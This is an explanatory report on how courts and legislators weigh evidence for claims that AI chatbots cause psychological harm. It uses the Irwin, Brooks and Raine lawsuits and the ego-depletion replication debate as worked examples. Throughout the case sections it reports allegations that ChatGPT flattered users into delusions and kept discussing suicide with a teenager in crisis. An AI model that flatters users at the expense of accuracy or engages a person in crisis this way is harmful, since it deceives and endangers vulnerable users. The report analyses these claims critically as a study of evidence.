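# Evidence standards for psychological harm claims about AI in regulation and litigation

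## What has to be proved, and to whom

Psychological harm claims about AI are allegations that using an AI system has damaged a person's mind or behaviour. Most concern chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The alleged harms include delusions, suicide, emotional dependence and a loss of critical thinking. Many claimants also say how the product does the damage, for example by disturbing the brain's dopamine signalling or by leaving a mental skill unpractised.

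American courts now have many of these claims before them. Kentucky brought the first state action against an AI chatbot in 2026, when it sued Character Technologies over Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Private plaintiffs have also sued, and California has consolidated many of their cases in one coordinated proceeding. Nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims in parallel (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

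### One allegation and four questions

Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, used ChatGPT for his job for about two years. According to the *Amended Complaint* (2025), which the advocacy group Tech Justice Law Project filed on his behalf, he began trying out ideas about physics with the chatbot in April 2025. It praised them, and he came to believe that he had found a way to travel faster than light. He sent 1,460 messages over two days in May and spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals between May and August. He had no earlier psychiatric history, and a psychiatrist who saw him in June diagnosed "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions."

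This is one side's account, and some of its details would help the defence. Irwin had gone through a painful breakup the previous December and had worked on his inventions during a period recorded in the chatbot's saved notes as "deep depression." In May he went days without sleep. His lawyers say his use rose from a normal five messages a day to 730 during the crisis, but the increase could be a cause of mania or a symptom of it. Irwin's suit is among the coordinated California cases, according to Tech Justice Law Project.

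In a case like this, a trial judge first has to decide whether the jury can hear the plaintiff's scientific experts, because defendants usually ask to exclude them. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), where young users and their parents are suing Meta, Snap, ByteDance and Google, the companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to exclude eleven experts. California precedent required her to decide whether the material behind each opinion gave it a reasonable basis or whether the opinion rested on "a leap of logic or conjecture," without judging how persuasive it was. For Irwin, the equivalent question is whether a careful expert could conclude from existing research that chatbots can cause psychosis.

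The jury has to decide a question about Irwin himself. In the social media cases, jurors must decide whether a company was negligent in designing or operating its product, and whether the design or operation was a "substantial factor" in the plaintiff's injury. Jurors in a civil case apply the preponderance of the evidence standard, under which a fact is proved once it is more likely than not. A juror who puts the chance at 55 percent must therefore find for the plaintiff on that point, though a scientist with the same doubt would probably consider the question open.

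An attorney general's case concerns harm to the public. In the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. The deception claim depends on comparing what OpenAI told parents and users about safety with what it sold them. For the unfairness claim, the state alleges substantial harm that outweighs the product's benefits and that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. The complaint includes stories much like Irwin's, such as that of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had broken modern cryptography. But these stories are illustrations, and much of what Florida seeks does not depend on what caused any one breakdown. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists the orders sought, which include bans on misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and on collecting minors' data without parental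 consent.

Legislators consider whether a rule, such as a mandatory warning or a limit on what a chatbot may remember about a child, would prevent enough future harm to justify its drawbacks for everyone else. They have no burden of proof to meet before they vote, though a court may later demand evidence if the law restricts speech.

| Decision-maker | Question | Standard | If it accepts a false claim | If it rejects a true claim |
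|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judge | May the jury hear this expert? | Sound reasoning from reliable material, whether or not it persuades | Jurors hear weak science, though the other side can cross-examine | Claimants may lose without a trial, in a coordinated proceeding perhaps all of them at once |
| Jury | Did the product's design injure this person? | Preponderance of the evidence | A company pays for an illness it did not cause | An injured person bears the cost |
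| Attorney general | Did the company deceive consumers or harm them unfairly? | Enough evidence to sue, then usually a preponderance in court | A court order changes the product for people it was not harming | The practice continues across the state |
| Legislature | Would a rule prevent enough harm to justify its cost? | Political judgment, subject to constitutional review | Everyone loses a useful feature, and perhaps some lawful speech | Harm continues until lawmakers return to the subject |

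### Causation, proof and the size of an effect

Lawyers distinguish general causation, which is whether an exposure can cause a type of harm at all, from specific causation, which is whether it caused a particular person's harm. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter written for American judges, illustrate general causation with research from the 1950s in which Doll, Hill and other epidemiologists reported a higher risk of lung cancer among smokers. That finding did not establish why any particular smoker fell ill, since a smoker might also have worked with asbestos. In Irwin's case, the psychiatrist's diagnosis is evidence of specific causation, but it cannot establish general causation because a doctor treating one patient has no comparison group and cannot see how many similar people would have become psychotic without a chatbot.

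An expert's opinion is admissible if the judge lets the jury hear it. Judge Kuhl drew on *Garner v. BNSF Railway*, in which a son blamed diesel exhaust for his father's lymphoma. The trial judge had excluded three experts, partly because no study linked that cancer to diesel. The appeals court reversed, holding that experts may draw an inference from related data even if no one has published the same conclusion. The ruling allowed the son's experts to testify before a jury but did not decide whether diesel exhaust causes lymphoma.

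Sufficiency is a separate test. The judge considers all the admitted evidence together and decides whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. Suppose Irwin's judge admits an expert who testifies that chatbots can cause psychosis, and Irwin then offers no evidence about what caused his own illness. The testimony is admissible, but the evidence as a whole is insufficient, so the judge can end the case without a verdict.

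Research on harm often reports the relative risk, which is the rate of a harm among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, and the absolute difference, which is the first rate minus the second. If 2 in every 10,000 non-users and 3 in every 10,000 heavy users had a first psychotic episode in a given year, the relative risk would be 1.5 and the absolute difference would be 1 in 10,000. Some courts use relative risk to estimate the chance that an exposure caused one claimant's illness. A legislator may care more about the absolute difference, which would mean 1,000 extra episodes a year among ten million heavy users if the chatbots were the cause.

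Effect size, written *d*, suits harms that researchers measure on a scale. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If heavy users average 52 on a loneliness scale, light users average 50 and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.2. The two groups' scores overlap almost entirely. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen heavy user would be lonelier than a randomly chosen light user about 56 percent of the time.

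A small *d* can still matter at the extremes. If the cut-off for severe loneliness is 70, two standard deviations above the light users' average, about 2.3 percent of light users and 3.6 percent of heavy users would score above it, a relative risk of nearly 1.6. A defence expert who calls the effect tiny and a plaintiff's expert who reports a rise of more than 50 percent in severe cases could be describing the same data. The arithmetic assumes that heavy use moves everyone's score by the same amount, but real exposures often affect a few people greatly and most people very little.

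Neither number shows what caused the difference. The Florida lawyers cite a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab in which participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialised less with other people. Heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have talked to the chatbot for longer.

### Evidence of harm and evidence of mechanism

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), the standard reference work for American judges, distinguishes whether people suffer a harm from how the harm comes about. Epidemiologists mainly address the first question by comparing groups of people, usually without controlling who is exposed to what. Toxicologists mainly address the second by exposing animals or human cells to known doses and studying what happens inside them. Knowing the mechanism helps scientists judge whether an association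 in a population is causal, and population data help show whether a laboratory effect also occurs in people.

For chatbots, the nearest counterparts to toxicology are brain recordings, short laboratory tasks and theories borrowed from psychiatry. The counterpart to epidemiology would be a count of psychotic episodes, suicide attempts or failed exams among users and comparable non-users. Researchers can find evidence of harm without knowing the mechanism, as Doll and Hill did when they compared outcomes for smokers and non-smokers without knowing what smoke does inside a lung cell.

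Claimants still have good reasons to offer a mechanism. It makes a correlation seem causal. If heavy users are lonelier, people can argue about which causes which, but the question feels settled once an expert adds that chatbots trigger dopamine and that dopamine drives people to come back. Courts legitimately give such reasoning some weight. The *Garner* judges accepted that separate lines of data can together supply "biological plausibility," and plausibility is one of the nine Bradford Hill factors that epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal. A mechanism also makes a mental injury sound like a bodily one. Florida's lawyers write that reliance on ChatGPT does "physiological" harm, and they cite a study in which scalp electrodes recorded weaker brain connectivity in people using such tools.

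The other reason is legal. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute, protects online platforms from liability for what third parties post on them. Judge Kuhl held that the social media companies could not be liable for harmful content from others, but could be liable for harm that their own design features caused. A plaintiff must therefore explain how the feature, as distinct from the posts, caused the harm. A chatbot generates its own text, but the First Amendment gives plaintiffs a similar reason to focus on design. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, legal experts told the Daily Journal that the case could depend on whether the Constitution protects the company's product. The parents' lawyers blamed "deliberate design choices," and Irwin's lawyers use the same phrase. They point to a memory function that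 OpenAI switched on by default, first-person expressions of empathy, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

The line between design and speech is harder to draw for chatbots than for social media. An engineer can turn off a chatbot's memory without changing the rest of the product, but flattery consists of the chatbot's words, so a company can plausibly argue that a claim about flattery is a claim about speech.

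A plausible mechanism is weak evidence when nobody has measured the outcome, and the theory in Irwin's complaint shows why. It rests on "aberrant salience," a term from psychosis research for attaching great significance to things that have none. For the theory to explain his illness, chatbot use must disturb dopamine signalling, the disturbance must make neutral events feel important, the person must explain that feeling through a delusion, and this must be what happened to Irwin. If each step is 80 percent likely given the steps before it, the whole chain is only 41 percent likely, which is below the civil standard of proof. (The chatbot might still have harmed him by some other route.)

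Some steps in this chain also have more support than others. The studies that Irwin's lawyers cite mainly concern patients with schizophrenia and people at high risk of psychosis, so they are relevant to the middle of the chain. The lawyers write only that the first step, such dopamine disturbance, "is believed to occur" with some chatbot and social media use, and the study in their footnote dates from 2012, ten years before ChatGPT's release. They call the risk "under-researched."

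A California trial judge excluded an expert opinion that gave indirect evidence more weight than outcomes in people. In the *Onglyza* litigation, which Judge Kuhl also discussed, an expert testified that a diabetes drug caused heart failure. The expert relied on a single clinical trial, whose investigators had warned that the result might be a false positive. The expert also considered animal data but left out observational studies in humans that had found no association. The appeal court upheld the exclusion.

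Dopamine is also a weak explanation because eating and listening to music release it too, so its release does not distinguish a harmful product from an enjoyable one. The features that Irwin's lawyers blame have the same problem. A chatbot that is always available and agreeable might draw a vulnerable man into a delusion, but it might also comfort a lonely one. The lawyers state that recent research links chatbots to psychosis-like experiences, but the first work they cite is a meta-analysis of how well chatbots relieve depression and anxiety.

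## Turning an accusation against a chatbot into a testable claim

In a complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT has caused several injuries, including that "users have lost critical thinking skills, and minors have become addicted." A researcher could not test this claim as written, because she would not know which users to recruit, what to measure or whom to compare them with.

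A judge or legislator can make an accusation against a chatbot testable by restating it in six parts. Four of them are population, exposure, comparison and outcome, which epidemiologists use to study pollutants. The other two are the mechanism, if the claimant offers one, and the time course, which matters because a user's troubles may have begun before the heavy use did.

1. Exposure: which product, version and feature, and how much use?
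2. Comparison: no chatbot, another chatbot, or the same one without the feature?
3. Population: what kind of person does the claim cover?
4. Outcome: what changed in the person's mind or behaviour, and how would anyone measure it?
5. Mechanism: what steps lead from the exposure to the outcome?
6. Time course: how soon should the harm appear, and what should happen when the exposure stops?

### Where the complaints fall short

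Many accusations treat "AI use" as a single exposure. Florida's lawyers cite a simulation by Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, to show that ChatGPT endangers teenagers. In 90 percent of trials, the chatbots supported a fictional depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. Clark tested several chatbots, so the pooled figure does not show how ChatGPT performed. He also measured only what the chatbots wrote, and no real teenager followed the advice.

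Exposure to ChatGPT varies with the version and how a person uses it. OpenAI has run it on successive models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5, and added the memory feature in 2024. Even on the same model, a person who asks for recipes has a very different exposure from one who discusses a private theory for ten hours a day.

Accusations often lack a comparison with people who don't use chatbots. *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc. Amended Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 560,000 people a week, or 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users, show possible signs of mania, psychosis or acute suicidal thinking. It gives no rate for people who never use chatbots, some of whom also become psychotic. Some of the 560,000 were presumably ill before they started using ChatGPT.

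The right comparison depends on the decision. A legislator considering a ban for minors needs to know how teenagers fare with and without chatbots. Brooks's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have built a safer ChatGPT, so they need to compare it with a version that lacks the disputed features. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions, because a flattering chatbot might be worse than a blunt one but still better than no chatbot for someone who has nobody to talk to.

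The population matters because plaintiffs have different psychiatric histories. Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian, had no history of mental illness, according to his lawyers. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had. Evidence that chatbots worsen an existing illness would support the California plaintiff's claim, but it would not show that they make healthy people ill.

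Claimants also lump many harms into one outcome. The law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) lists seven groups of injuries in its suit against Character.AI, ranging from negative body image to psychosis. Suppose a study counted anyone with anxiety or a suicide attempt as harmed. If 1,000 of 10,000 light users and 1,100 of 10,000 heavy users were anxious, and one other person in each group attempted suicide, the combined outcome would be 10 percent more common among heavy users. A careless expert could then testify that heavy use raises the risk of "anxiety or suicide attempts," even though suicide attempts were equally common in both groups.

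Some items on these lists are exposures rather than outcomes. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2026), the state's Attorney General alleges that Character.AI encourages "suicide, self-injury, isolation, and psychological manipulation." Manipulation is an exposure because it is something the product does to a user. The Attorney General also alleges that the chatbots exposed minors to sexual conduct, which a court could treat as wrongful without any study of its psychological effects.

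A vague time course makes a claim almost impossible to contradict. Brooks's lawyers write that chatbot-related delusions can emerge "after a few days of chatbot use, or after several months," and almost any onset would fit that description.

### "Addiction" and "AI psychosis"

The words "addiction" and "addicted" in the complaints are not diagnoses, though they sound like them. Gibbs Mura's announcement lists "addiction" without defining it, and the Kentucky Attorney General took the phrase "extremely addicted" from a news headline.

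Florida's lawyers come closer to a definition. They cite researchers at Drexel University who read teenagers' Reddit posts about relying too much on companion chatbots and found all six components of behavioural addiction:

- salience, when the activity dominates a person's thoughts
- mood modification, when the person uses it to change how they feel
- tolerance, when they need more of it over time
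- withdrawal, when they feel bad without it
- conflict, when it damages relationships or other activities
- relapse, when they return to it after trying to stop

Finding all six signs across many posts does not mean that any one teenager had all six. Posts by people describing their own overuse also cannot show how common the problem is. And several of the signs fit ordinary attachment, since a teenager in love may think constantly about someone and be miserable when they are apart.

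The World Health Organization's diagnosis of gaming disorder could be the basis for a stricter test. It requires that a person lose control over gaming, put it ahead of other activities and continue despite harm, with serious impairment that usually lasts at least a year. There is no equivalent diagnosis for chatbot use, but an expert could adapt these criteria and state them before looking at any data. A student who chats for five hours a day and still sleeps, studies and sees friends would not meet them.

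Psychosis has an accepted meaning, but "AI psychosis" is used inconsistently about whether the chatbot is a cause. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a narrative review, defines psychosis as a clinically significant distortion of reality, mainly through delusions or hallucinations, and notes that "AI psychosis" is not a formal diagnosis. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* uses the phrase only as a descriptive label and makes no causal claims. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) uses it for psychosis that is either "induced" by chatbots or "associated" with them. An induced illness has the chatbot as a cause, while an associated one may only have occurred at the same time. An expert who cites associated cases as proof that chatbots induce psychosis is assuming the causation they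 need to prove.

The label "AI psychosis" is also circular as an outcome, because every case involves a chatbot by definition. Counting such cases cannot show whether chatbot users become psychotic more often than other people. A researcher should count all new cases of psychosis, diagnosed by clinicians who do not know whether the patient used a chatbot.

Brooks's lawyers prefer the term "AI-related delusional disorder," which resembles an established diagnosis. American psychiatrists normally diagnose delusional disorder only when delusions have lasted at least a month, but Brooks's episode lasted about three weeks.

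### Four kinds of allegation

Most of the psychological claims in the complaints of 2025 and 2026 concern delusions, suicide, dependence on a companion chatbot or a loss of thinking skills. A single case can involve several of these. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a suicide and also alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model in many of these cases, to be an "addictive confidant." The table gives one testable version of each kind of claim.

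| | Reinforced delusions | Encouragement of suicide | Companion dependence | Loss of thinking skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Long talks with a chatbot that agrees with implausible ideas | A chatbot that keeps discussing suicide with a user in crisis | Daily open-ended chat with a chatbot character | Writing coursework with a chatbot |
| Comparison | The same chatbot, adjusted to challenge such ideas | The same chatbot, set to refuse and point to help | The same app without open-ended chat | The same coursework with a search engine |
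| Population | Adults with no history of psychosis | Users who have mentioned suicide | Users aged 13 to 17 | University students |
| Outcome | New delusions, as rated by a clinician | Suicide attempts in hospital records | Loss of control over use, with lost sleep, schooling or friendships | Score on a reasoning test without a chatbot |
| Mechanism | Agreement removes doubt | Replies weaken reasons to live or to tell family | The character displaces friends | Skills fade without practice |
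| Time course | Within four weeks of heavy use | Within days of the conversations | Within two months, easing after access ends | By the end of term, and still present three months later |

In the suicide cases, Adam Raine's parents come closest to stating a comparison. Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc. First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT at first refused to discuss self-harm, that OpenAI instructed it in May 2024 to stay in such conversations, and that the company removed suicide from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. It also alleges that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold.

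The dates weaken part of this argument. The same lawyers allege that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with Adam by January, so the February change cannot explain how those conversations began. It might explain why they became more frequent, but so might his worsening distress. The May 2024 change came before he started using ChatGPT regularly, so his use before and after it can't be compared. A researcher would have to compare many users in crisis under the old and new rules.

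OpenAI also disputes the time course. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that Adam reported recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that is right, the relevant evidence concerns people already at risk. By contrast, the Tech Justice Law lawyers representing Mathias Habib's family allege that he was a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems before ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering.

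To support their claim of companion dependence, Kentucky's lawyers rely heavily on the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide. His parents allegedly noticed a sharp decline one to two months after he began using Character.AI, and he wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of its characters. The state took this account from his mother's earlier lawsuit, so the two complaints describe the same death. Brooks also appears in both his own suit and Florida's. Estimating the number of victims by counting complaints would therefore count some people twice.

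Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s on 24 November 2025. Researchers could check whether sleep and school attendance then improved among its 17-year-old users relative to 18-year-olds, who kept access. Kentucky alleges that children evade the limit by giving false birthdates, which would make any benefit look smaller than it is.

Much of Florida's evidence on thinking skills does not measure whether people have lost a skill. Besides the brain recordings, the lawyers cite a study in which students who researched a topic with ChatGPT argued less well than students who used a search engine, and a survey in which workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking. People who argue less well or make less effort with a chatbot may still reason as well as before without it. To show a loss, researchers would have to test the same people without a chatbot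 before and after months of use. If the allegation is that children never acquire the skill, researchers would have to compare them with classmates who learned without a chatbot.

### A worked example: Allan Brooks

Brooks's lawyers allege that OpenAI's design choices created "a sycophantic, manipulative product that drove Allan to delusional thinking and mental health crisis."

Brooks's lawyers, like Irwin's, blame a combination of largely the same design features, so the first step is to pick one. Agreement is a good choice because it is measurable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran OpenAI's own classifiers on one of Brooks's conversations, and they flagged "unwavering agreement" in more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages. Without figures for ordinary conversations, it is hard to know how unusual that is. The lawyers also point to an April 2025 update that OpenAI admitted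 was "noticeably more sycophantic." But OpenAI said it had withdrawn that update, and Brooks's trouble began in May, so a study should measure agreement directly rather than infer it from the date.

The complaint contains two possible comparisons, and both are flawed. The first is with Brooks's earlier use of ChatGPT. He had used it for nearly two years without trouble, but mostly for things like emails and recipes, so his topics and hours of use changed along with the product. The second is with Google's Gemini. Brooks escaped the delusion after describing his discoveries to Gemini, whose reply put the chance that they were real at "approaching 0%." But Gemini's reply was based on a summary in a new conversation, while ChatGPT's replies followed weeks of discussion. A new ChatGPT conversation might have produced the same answer. A fairer comparison would be with a version of the same model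 that has the same memory but is adjusted to challenge implausible claims.

The population is adults with no history of psychosis who discuss a theory of their own at length.

The outcome is harder to define. Psychiatrists usually describe a delusion as a false belief that persists despite contrary evidence. Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and began to give up his belief when another source contradicted it. OpenAI's experts could argue that he was misled but never psychotic. Being misled can still injure someone, but a claim based on that injury would not depend on research about psychosis. A study could measure how strongly people hold their beliefs, on a scale from 0 to 100, and have clinicians assess psychotic symptoms separately.

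Besides the dopamine theory, the lawyers propose that the chatbot creates an "echo chamber of one." If it does, people should become more certain after the chatbot agrees with them. Lost sleep is a rival explanation. Brooks allegedly spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, or about 14 hours a day, and severe sleep loss can itself bring on psychotic symptoms. If sleep loss caused the harm, a blunt but equally absorbing chatbot would do as much damage, and a time limit would help more than a less flattering model. The study should therefore record how much participants sleep.

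Brooks's own history suggests a time course of about four weeks. The restated claim is then:

> Some adults with no history of psychosis already discuss a theory of their own with GPT-4o for at least two hours a day. If researchers randomly assign these adults either to keep the standard version or to use one that challenges implausible claims, then after four weeks the standard group will believe their theories more strongly than the other group, by at least 10 points out of 100.

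If a large enough study ruled out a difference of 10 points, the claim would be false. The design also avoids giving anyone a more flattering chatbot than the one they already use. The study would have to use GPT-4o, since a newer model might flatter less.

A positive result would show that agreement strengthens dubious beliefs, but not that it causes psychosis. Testing for psychosis directly would take far more people. If 2 in 10,000 users of the challenging version and 3 in 10,000 users of the standard version developed psychosis each year, researchers would need about 390,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few outside researchers could run a trial of that size. OpenAI, which had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, could compare people who received an update early with people who received it later, but it would need their consent to check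 their medical records.

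## Checking whether a proposed mechanism is real: the case of ego depletion

Psychologists have tested one proposed mechanism, ego depletion, for more than 25 years and disagree about whether it is real. Hundreds of published experiments support the effect, but it nearly disappeared when many laboratories looked for it together.

Ego depletion is a temporary loss of self-control in someone who has just exerted it. Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998 that this happens because self-control draws on a limited resource. In their best-known experiment, students who had to eat radishes while fresh cookies sat in front of them gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle than students who could eat the cookies. In most later experiments, researchers also randomly assign people to a first task that does or does not require self-control, then give everyone the same second task.

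### A popular theory and its fuel

*The Strength Model of Self-Control* (Baumeister, Vohs and Tice, 2007) compared self-control to a muscle that tires and named blood glucose as "an important component" of the resource that self-control uses up. Glucose made the theory sound biological, much as dopamine does for the claims in the complaints against chatbots.

It also fitted badly with some of the results. Baumeister reports in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* that depleted people could still perform well if they were offered a good incentive. Money does not raise blood sugar, so these people cannot have run out of fuel. Baumeister revised the theory to hold that people conserve their energy before it runs low. The revised theory is harder to refute because it allows a depleted person to do badly or well, though Baumeister adds that people who rally are even more depleted afterwards, which researchers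 could check. *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* (2025) notes that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have since cast doubt on the role of glucose.

The theory also seemed to explain decisions outside the laboratory. In 2011 Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported that Israeli parole judges granted far more requests just after a meal break than just before one. Many readers concluded that deciding case after case had worn the judges down. But the cases were not heard in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that prisoners without lawyers, who usually fare worse, tended to come last before a break. Judges might also save long cases that were likely to succeed for after lunch. The pattern could therefore be real even if depletion did not cause it.

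By 2010 the laboratory evidence looked strong. Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 tests from 83 studies and calculated an average effect size (*d*) of 0.62. At that size, a random member of the rested group would outperform a random member of the depleted group about 67 percent of the time.

### How an effect of zero can look large

Hagger's team had pooled published studies. Journals accept positive findings more readily than null ones, and researchers who expect a rejection may never write up a null result. This publication bias can make an effect look much larger than it is.

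Suppose the true effect is zero and researchers run 1,000 experiments, each comparing two groups of 25 people. Chance will make the two averages differ a little every time. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, in no more than 5 percent of experiments (p ≤ 0.05). With groups of this size, the smallest significant *d* is the critical *t* value, 2.01, multiplied by the square root of 2/25, or about 0.57.

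About 25 of the 1,000 experiments will reach that size in the direction the theory predicts. If journals publish only those 25, readers will see no failures, and the average published effect will be about 0.7. The published average would also be about 0.7 if the true effect were 0.1, so readers can learn almost nothing about the true size from that average.

Baumeister calls it absurd to explain the published record by luck. He argues that lucky results would fall equally in both directions, yet almost no published experiment has found that people do better when depleted. That would be a good objection if every significant result were published, but a researcher who finds the opposite of what a popular theory predicts may distrust the result and leave it unpublished.

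A better objection is that luck alone would require thousands of hidden failures. At one success in 40, 198 successes would take almost 8,000 experiments. But researchers can raise the success rate without faking anything. If they measure five unrelated outcomes and report whichever one worked, their chance of a success rises from 2.5 percent to about 12 percent, and 198 successes would take about 1,700 experiments. That is still a lot, so selection may have inflated a small real effect instead of creating one from nothing.

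Statisticians can look for signs of this selection. An experiment with 100 people per group reaches significance at a *d* of about 0.28, and one with 400 per group at about 0.14. If journals publish mainly significant results, small studies will therefore report larger effects than big ones. Evan Carter and Michael McCullough found this pattern in Hagger's data. When they fitted a line through the results and extended it to an imaginary study large enough to eliminate chance, the estimated effect changed from positive to negative, according to *Cognitive Reserve?* (2024). Carter and others then ran a new meta-analysis that included unpublished studies and left out questionable tasks. They found a reliable effect only on standardised test scores, according to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*.

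Such corrections can remove real effects along with the bias. If small studies used more demanding tasks, for example, their larger effects might be genuine. Michael Inzlicht and two colleagues argued that these techniques alone could not settle whether the effect was zero, so researchers needed new data free of selective reporting.

### Two large replications and the defenders' replies

In a preregistered replication, researchers fix their methods and analysis in public before they collect any data. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues ran such a replication with 2,141 people across 23 laboratories, reported in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016). Participants in the depletion group saw words on a screen and pressed a button only when a word contained an "e" that was not next to another vowel. Everyone then did a task with rows of digits such as 121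 and 112. The target digit in both rows is 2, and its value matches its position in 121, where it is second, but not in 112, where it is third (Association for Psychological Science).

The average effect was 0.04, and the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.07 to 0.15. The 2014 experiment that the laboratories copied had reported an effect of 0.69, according to Discover. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) pointed out in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise with Replication Science* that all but one of the laboratories had predicted an effect. Only three found one, and one of those three effects was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

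Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, replied that the replication had not tested ego depletion. In the original letter task, participants first cross out every "e" on a page until it becomes a habit, then have to resist the habit when the rule changes. The replicators had skipped the first stage, so participants had "nothing to override." Participants also reported that the task was frustrating but not tiring. Baumeister had suggested several established procedures, but the organisers accepted only computerised tasks that would work in any language. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, added that the original text had been hard to read, so it demanded closer attention.

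The complaint about habit is reasonable but not decisive. Hagger and Chatzisarantis answered that people under time pressure feel an urge to respond to any "e" and have to suppress it. They also pointed to earlier research that used the letter task without the habit stage. Defenders of a theory cannot accept such experiments as evidence only when the results support the theory.

Dang also reanalysed the replication data and found that people in the depletion group who reported more fatigue did worse on the digits. Baumeister treats this as confirmation of the theory, but nobody assigned the fatigue at random. People who are poor at attention tasks would probably find the harder letter task more tiring and also do worse on the digits, even if the first task had no effect on the second.

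Baumeister and Vohs accepted that the burden of proof was now on them and promised a replication with well-tested procedures. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) was the result, and it is the best test of their objections. Experts on depletion nominated tasks, and the participating laboratories judged which would work. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people.

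Twenty of the laboratories used the letter task on paper, with the habit stage restored. Participants then tried to trace figures, two of them impossible, without lifting the pen, and the researchers recorded their attempts and how long they persisted. In the other 16 laboratories, participants wrote a story about a recent trip, and the depletion group had to avoid every word containing an "a" or an "n." Participants then estimated answers to questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has. To keep the analysts from favouring a result, a data handler swapped the labels on the main outcomes before passing on the data.

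The average effect was 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of around 0.30, which the team had chosen in advance as a fair prediction.

It is much harder to argue here that the manipulation was too weak. In the story task, the depletion group rated their task as far more effortful than the others did (*d* = 3.09), but the difference on the later questions was only 0.01. The letter task raised rated effort by only 0.46 and was followed by a larger difference of 0.12, though even that was not significant. If effort drained a resource, one might expect the opposite pattern, although the two follow-up tasks may have differed in sensitivity. The clearest sign of depletion was that people who had done the harder letter task gave up on the figures about 27 seconds sooner, after roughly 16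 and a half minutes instead of 17.

Defenders of ego depletion object that reported fatigue, which Baumeister and Vohs consider the closest thing to a reliable sign of depletion, rose by only 0.24 in this study. They also point out that the team's preregistered rules excluded 30 percent of participants. Including everyone raised the estimated effect only from 0.06 to 0.08, though that was enough to make it statistically significant. Baumeister complains that an editor made the team confine this result to a supplement. At 0.08, a randomly chosen rested person would outperform a depleted one about 52 percent of the time.

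*Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) argues that the study is evidence neither for nor against the effect. Baumeister goes further and says that genuine failures to find the effect are very rare, because researchers who find nothing have usually failed to create the depleted state. Checking this requires measuring depletion separately from its effect on the second task. Yet in 2016 he and Vohs wrote that people usually cannot report such changes in themselves. If worse performance is the only dependable sign of depletion, no experiment could count against the theory.

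Another possibility is that only some people become depleted. A 2010 experiment with 60 participants suggested that the effect occurs only in people who believe willpower is limited. *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?* (Carruth, Ramos and Miyake, 2023) describes that experiment's statistical evidence as "on shaky ground." Vohs's team also found no such pattern in their much larger sample.

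The evidence is better for stronger versions of the effect. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Dang and colleagues, 2021) used the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, followed by a task that required them to look away from a sudden signal. Across 12 laboratories and 1,775 people, the effect was 0.10, which was statistically significant, and it rose to 0.16 when participants who might have been responding at random were excluded. In 2025 Dang, Xiao and colleagues published another preregistered replication from several laboratories. Baumeister reports that it found one of the largest effects of any such project in social psychology, and he says the case should now be settled.

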